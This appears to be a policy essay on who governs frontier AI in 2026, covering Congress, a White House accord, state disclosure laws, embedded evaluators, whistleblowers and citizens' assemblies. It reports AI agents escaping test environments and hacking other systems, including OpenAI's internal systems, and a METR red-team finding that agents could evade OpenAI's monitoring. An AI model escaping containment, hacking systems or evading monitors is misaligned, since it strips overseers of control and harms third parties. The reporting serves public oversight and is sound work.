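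Daniel Kokotajlo was less impressed. He told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that there had been several rogue swarms, at least one of which had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal systems, but that METR could investigate only one. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Representative Casar's office objected that six days of supervised access for hand-picked investigators did not amount to public release. The access was unusually deep, but OpenAI chose the incident and the week, so the inquiry could not establish how often such incidents happened.

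Members of Congress sought answers about events that were by then two months old. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment, citing an employee who had told *Time* that related incidents had "been happening for a while." Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that Senator Josh Hawley had opened a probe and sent Altman 16 questions. The attention had some effect on the company. Axios credits the breach with leading OpenAI to slow the release of one model, and on September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of another over safety concerns, but the company made both decisions itself.

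### The White House accord, September 2026

The day after that halt, President Trump signed a one-page accord with six technology leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

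The accord's formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe its four voluntary points. Between them, these call for the companies to:

- run internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they are aligned;
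- give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking other systems;
- hire an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work;
- set up a committee of the board to review what the internal and external auditors report.

Trump and top AI leaders agreed to a voluntary accord on AI standards. Zuckerberg said the leaders had drafted the list of principles themselves, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* reported (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Some of the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord. It has no penalties or deadlines, although it allows that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time." Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other.

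Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise," and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement. Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom NPR calls the new AI czar (*Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the government's personnel director. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. That makes six people, and it isn't clear whether the Force replaced the committee or will exist alongside it.

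The Force resembles the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*. Both are small, were created by the President rather than by law, and followed a public scare about AI that its makers did not control. But the fictional committee has company executives as voting members, approves changes to the model specification and can stop a model's use. The Force has only officials, who answer to Trump and his chief of staff. It has no budget or statutory authority, and its stated job is to coordinate the government's dealings with companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. In late 2026, the powers held by the fictional committee were still divided among competing companies, which spread the decisions over more people, though few of them were outsiders.

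Andrew Ferguson, one of the Force's leaders, does have legal powers as chairman of the trade commission. He has opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped their test environments.

Trump posted the text of the accord the same evening, so the public could read it only after the signing. Company leaders and House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the meeting. No outside party can enforce the commitments, though Congress could override them by passing an ordinary law.

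### What voters want

Americans would mostly support such a law. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Respondents gave up nothing by favoring guardrails in that poll, but in April and May 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Eighty percent said yes. When asked who should test AI systems, 72 percent chose independent experts.

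The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Sixty-four percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. The 64 percent combines people who want a ban with people who would go ahead after enough testing, and these groups could disagree sharply about any real decision. The polls show the public's distrust of companies more clearly than they show whom people would put in charge instead.

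AI then became a major issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January. Insiders also funded political groups. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were early backers of Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favored strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, concluded from such spending that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it."

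### What Congress has done

Two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the July attack, House members proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models. Six of them, from both parties, also proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models (Reuters, 2026). By early December, Congress had passed neither bill nor any other broad law on AI. Karen Kornbluh, who advocates regulation, lists the main proposals in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026).

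| Backers | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar, Sen. Bernie Sanders | Ban recursive self-improvement |
| Reps. Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Make the largest developers keep a working off switch for their most powerful models |
| Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Require incident reports, have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use, and make developers liable for foreseeable injuries |
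| Sen. Mark Kelly | Have federal agencies define AI hazard levels, and the safeguards for each, within six months |

The first and third proposals matter most for an intelligence explosion because they cover work inside a company, not only the products it sells. But bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to start again. Trump opposes federal legislation and could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Johnson has said that rapid change made the House's earlier AI recommendations obsolete. *AI 2027* predicts that Congress would be too slow, and events since July mostly support this prediction.

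Supporters of action also disagree about what to do. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, Daniel Castro describes two possible rival coalitions. Progressives and populist conservatives would restrain AI companies, while moderates in both parties would fund safety research and speed up adoption. He prefers the second coalition and warns that the first would weaken American companies. A divided majority might pass incident-reporting rules without regulating automated research.

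Senator Elissa Slotkin has suggested making Congress faster with a bipartisan committee of both chambers, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposes a similar committee specifically for automated AI research. The atomic committee could write legislation, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it fully informed. But it had only eighteen members, did much of its work in secret and came to promote the industry it oversaw before Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI version could give elected outsiders timely knowledge of internal research, but it would need to publish much of what it learned for the rest of the public to benefit.

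### Europe and the United Nations

The European Commission already has powers that Congress is still debating. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the European Union and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because agents from both companies had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers those tests. If they are right, the Commission can regulate what the companies sell in Europe but not the work that would drive an intelligence explosion.

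António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked governments on November 23 to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, but he can't compel them to. Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology, according to Kornbluh. The United States and China did agree in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which would help their leaders warn each other but gives nobody else a say.

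### What company leaders say about who should govern

In May 2023, six months before the board crisis, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* on OpenAI's website. They proposed an international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to oversee AI projects above a certain capability. They also wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds and defaults of AI systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to arrange it.

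OpenAI's conduct was less consistent. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license powerful models. *Time* reported the next month that the company had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI law. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous." In July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, he was in Washington to argue for a quick rollout of its latest model. In late September he told CNBC that OpenAI was "pacing" its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model. The attack was new evidence, which can be a good reason to change position, but OpenAI chose each change itself and could change course again.

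Amodei has been more candid about the problem. When CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman to make such decisions, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," and said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making them. He wants strong regulation and has said he would accept a verifiable pause if it were truly global and included China, which he thinks unlikely. Without one, he would "pace the frontier" in democracies while export controls and better security slow China down.

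Anthropic has nevertheless kept competing. *Time* reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, arguing that stopping on its own would not help if rivals carried on. In the prospectus for its stock offering, Anthropic warned that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify."

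Altman and Musk have also endorsed pacing the frontier. Kokotajlo told the Senate that none of them had meaningfully done it, and that real pacing would show up as slower progress toward automated research. According to Kornbluh, METR later found that Anthropic's models were instead improving at about twice their earlier pace. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the executives should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. Any single company can indeed slow down without permission, but the executives' reply that it would lose its place if it did so alone is also plausible. Their reply is an argument for a binding rule, which the accord they signed in September does not contain.

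In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favored surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

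Of these answers, only Amodei's appeal to democratic processes addresses which humans should decide. A group of humans also stays in charge in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, but that group has between ten and twenty people.

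## What transparency rules, whistleblowers and citizens' assemblies could change

Most proposals for involving more people in these decisions start with disclosure, because outsiders can't object to a model they don't know exists. Daniel Kokotajlo has campaigned for disclosure since he left OpenAI in 2024, and he now asks for far more than he did at first.

### Kokotajlo's proposals

Kokotajlo and Dean Ball disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The next month they published what they did agree on, in FAI's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Frontier developers would:

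- tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, without explaining how they achieved it;
- publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow;
- publish their safety cases, meaning their arguments for why a model won't cause a catastrophe, with redactions where necessary;
- protect employees who report legal violations or extreme risks.

Under the first measure, the public would have learned about Agent-4 in *AI 2027* without a leak. But a company wouldn't need a regulator to approve its safety case, so it could continue despite criticism.

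In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), Kokotajlo wrote that he used to oppose openness because he thought it would start a race. He now believed that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China would find out anyway, as Stalin did about the Manhattan Project. He guessed that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it.

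Kokotajlo suggested that once a company's models reached certain benchmark scores, it should publish its best internal results and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it was using internally. By comparison, about 250 people know about the model Agent-2 in the scenario *AI 2027*. Employees would be free to criticize the company's safety case online without asking permission. Kokotajlo expected these measures to improve the debate, but he conceded that "the same tiny group of biased people" would still make the decisions.

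In Senate testimony in September 2026, Kokotajlo asked for much more transparency and for the government to move computing power away from automating AI research. Recent estimates suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of their computing power for AI research and development. In his example, that share would fall to 10 percent, leaving their researchers with a fifth as much, and the rest could go to customers and safety research. A limit like this would take part of the decision away from the companies. It would also depend on disclosure, because officials would need to see how a company uses its chips to tell whether it has complied.

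### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published two months before the testimony, contains the most radical transparency proposal. It assumes that the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly and slow it down, and that each needs to verify that the other is keeping the deal. Its preferred scheme, total research transparency, would make nearly all frontier AI research public but keep model weights secret.

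Companies would have to separate two kinds of data center. Inference data centers would run only approved models. Anyone could send them a request, but only a model's verified output could leave. Research data centers would handle training and experiments. Any AI that does AI research would also have to run there, because that research could lead to an intelligence explosion. American and Chinese auditors would make sure each company logs what it does in its research data centers.

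An opaque database would hold the weights, some of the training data and a few other secrets, and nobody, including the company's own researchers, could look inside it. An internal database would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the AIs' written reasoning. Anyone could request material from the internal database, and whatever left the site would also go into a public database. Outsiders could buy computing time at the site and experiment on a model still in training.

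To stop a thief from sending out the weights disguised as something else, the site would limit all outgoing data to about 1 megabyte a second and auction the capacity. That is plenty for text and code. At that rate, a hypothetical 5-terabyte model would take about 58 days to leak. The thief would need the whole channel throughout, and the public could inspect everything that came out. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the time to about two weeks, so the limit mainly gives people time to notice the theft.

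*AI 2040* compares this with two more secretive arrangements that would still let the two governments check on each other. In all three, finished weights can go to the inference data centers.

| Arrangement | What else leaves the research site | Who can examine a safety case | Share of algorithms likely to leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research | Anyone | 67% |
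| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, and researchers going home | Staff and auditors, plus the public where redactions allow | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing; researchers stay on site | Staff and auditors | 14% |

The percentages are very rough guesses, and the AI Futures Project says it has no security expertise. If the guesses are about right, filtering protects only another fifth of the algorithms, because researchers can memorize an idea and leave with it. That seems a small gain compared with what the public would lose. Algorithmic security would protect much more, but outsiders would have to trust whatever the people inside decided.

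One objection to publishing algorithms is that it would help anyone running a covert project. The AI Futures Project replies that algorithms are extremely hard to keep from a determined state anyway, and that limiting how many new ones companies develop is better protection. It worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. The reply is reasonable if the slowdown holds, but otherwise publication would speed up every project, including the secret ones.

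Companies would also lose their trade secrets. An employee of the evaluator METR, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, likes the plan but calls it a very tall order, because it would nearly wipe out the companies' extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of the United States' lead over China. The AI Futures Project considers the loss of trade secrets an advantage, because a company that has to share every new algorithm has little reason to race for one. It gives the example of models that reason in a form humans can't read. Many researchers think these would be dangerous, but each company has a reason to develop them before its rivals do. The public might therefore benefit from the plan, but the project expects both the companies and the White House to resist it. The project also admits that companies might avoid safety tests whose results could embarrass them.

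With total research transparency, outsiders would know almost as much as insiders, and almost as early. Legislators and judges would no longer have to rely on a company's employees to interpret the evidence. But only the American and Chinese governments could ban a line of research, so ordinary people would still have to act through them to stop it, which would be very difficult in China.

### What state laws require

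Real disclosure rules are much weaker. Until 2026 they were mostly voluntary, and companies didn't always follow them. Google had promised the Biden White House that it would publish safety reports for major releases, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its test results, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposes a legal minimum for transparency. The largest developers would have to publish a framework for managing severe risks and summarize their safety tests when they deploy a model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so that existing whistleblower laws would protect an employee who exposed the lie. These rules would mostly inform the public about products, although a framework can also cover a developer's internal work.

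California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows a similar approach but adds reports on internal deployment. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, copies much of SB 53. The table covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It draws on the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and on a law firm's summary, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

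| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Public | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model | Same |
| Officials only | Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Same, but the state must agree to any other schedule |
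| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones |

So a company in California can't use a model like Agent-3 internally for long without sending the state a summary of the catastrophic risks it has assessed. The public won't see that summary, because California exempts it from public records requests and restricts it to officials who need to know. Three months is also a long wait in a fast takeoff. With an AI R&D progress multiplier of 10, as in June 2027 of *AI 2027*, a company would make two and a half years of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time.

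An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made risk assessments of internal models public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists this among the provisions that legislators dropped to satisfy opponents, along with independent audits from 2030 and a maximum fine of $10 million. The final law's maximum fine is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. Neither state gave its officials the power to halt a model.

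The definitions leave further gaps. Losing control of a model counts as a critical incident if it kills or injures someone. If no one is hurt, it counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI could therefore have argued that it didn't have to report the attack on Hugging Face.

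Both laws also define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Neither law seems to require a risk summary for those models. California's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to the definition by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

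Federal action could also override both laws. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks these two could be prime targets. But an executive order alone can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court or Congress would have to act. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would make large developers disclose catastrophic risks but bar states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

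A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Companies would have to show that they were taking reasonable precautions (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). This could be a good trade for the public, because elected officials would gain the power to block models, which neither state has. It would help much less if that power applied only to releases.

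Congress had passed neither draft by early December, so California's law still applied. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state rules to keep differing after the midterms but thinks a federal standard is possible. The federal government reviews new models before release only if developers volunteer. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) criticizes the government's standards as opaque.

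### Evaluators inside the companies

State officials mostly see what a company writes about itself. An outside evaluator can check its claims, but only as far as the company allows. When METR prepared a report on the risk of AI companies losing control of their models, it had to justify each question in advance, and company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. According to Planned Obsolescence, the companies could redact their information as they saw fit, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss all of it. A friend of the author compared this to auditing a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether any doors might be unlocked.

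Companies gave some evaluators better access in late 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that six METR staff members would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

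Outsiders with this kind of access have already found serious problems. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that agents could evade it in several ways. When the testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. It now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The timing suggests that outsiders helped change how a company supervises its own research, which few laws have done.

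Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners work for the government, which can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. METR can only publish its findings and hope the company or someone else acts on them. Even a short delay could matter in a fast takeoff, since the evaluators might be describing a model the company had already replaced.

### Whistleblowers

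Employees usually learn of a danger before evaluators do, but they may lose money if they talk about it. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity because he wouldn't sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signers weren't illegal.

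SB 53 partly fixes this. It bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law, and from forbidding such reports by contract. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This burden of proof matters because companies can usually find another reason to dismiss someone. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, citing an unrelated allegation that she denies.

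Yet California's law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Legislators removed contractors late in the process, one of the changes Winshell (2025) criticizes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Other workers keep their general right to report illegal acts. Covered employees can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but this law doesn't protect them if they go to a newspaper. It would not protect the employee who leaks the Agent-4 memo in *AI 2027*. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

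A government project would make whistleblowing even harder. Someone with a security clearance can lawfully share classified information only with authorized people, such as an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Kokotajlo predicts in *Training AGI in Secret* that company leaders would tell the President about their project early. He expects that if an employee then spoke out, the President would think "Traitor!" rather than start an investigation.

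Congress could protect whistleblowers at AI companies nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to do so in May 2025, but in August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen and pass its proposals. Even with a good law, regulators would need the power to act when an employee reports a dangerous model.

### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, organizers choose ordinary people by lot, adjust the group to resemble the population, and have them question experts before making recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty people met over three weekends between February and April. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March, before the assembly had finished, so its members could not change the text.

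A less traditional exercise led to a small change in a model specification. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them online, but didn't meet to discuss them. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a set of principles, which overlapped by about half with its own, and trained an experimental model on them. In March 2024 it added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. However, Anthropic chose the question and decided which answers to use.

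An assembly could do its work within months, especially if a government had already chosen its members. Belgium's panel needed about eight weeks from first meeting to last. If algorithmic progress were ten times faster than usual, those eight weeks would contain about a year and a half of ordinary progress, so an assembly would be too slow to judge each new model. It would do better to settle broad questions early, such as whether an AI should serve all humans or only Americans. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it seems, since American courts already let jurors without security clearances see classified evidence in some trials.

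Getting anyone to obey an assembly is the harder problem. Ireland's assembly on abortion led to a change in the constitution because parliament put the question to a referendum, about a year and a half after the assembly first met. An intelligence explosion would require a faster process. Congress could, for example, let a standing panel delay the internal use of a new model by thirty days. If AI were making algorithmic progress ten times faster, the delay would set the developer back by about ten months of progress at the ordinary pace, so the developer would lobby hard against giving the panel that power.
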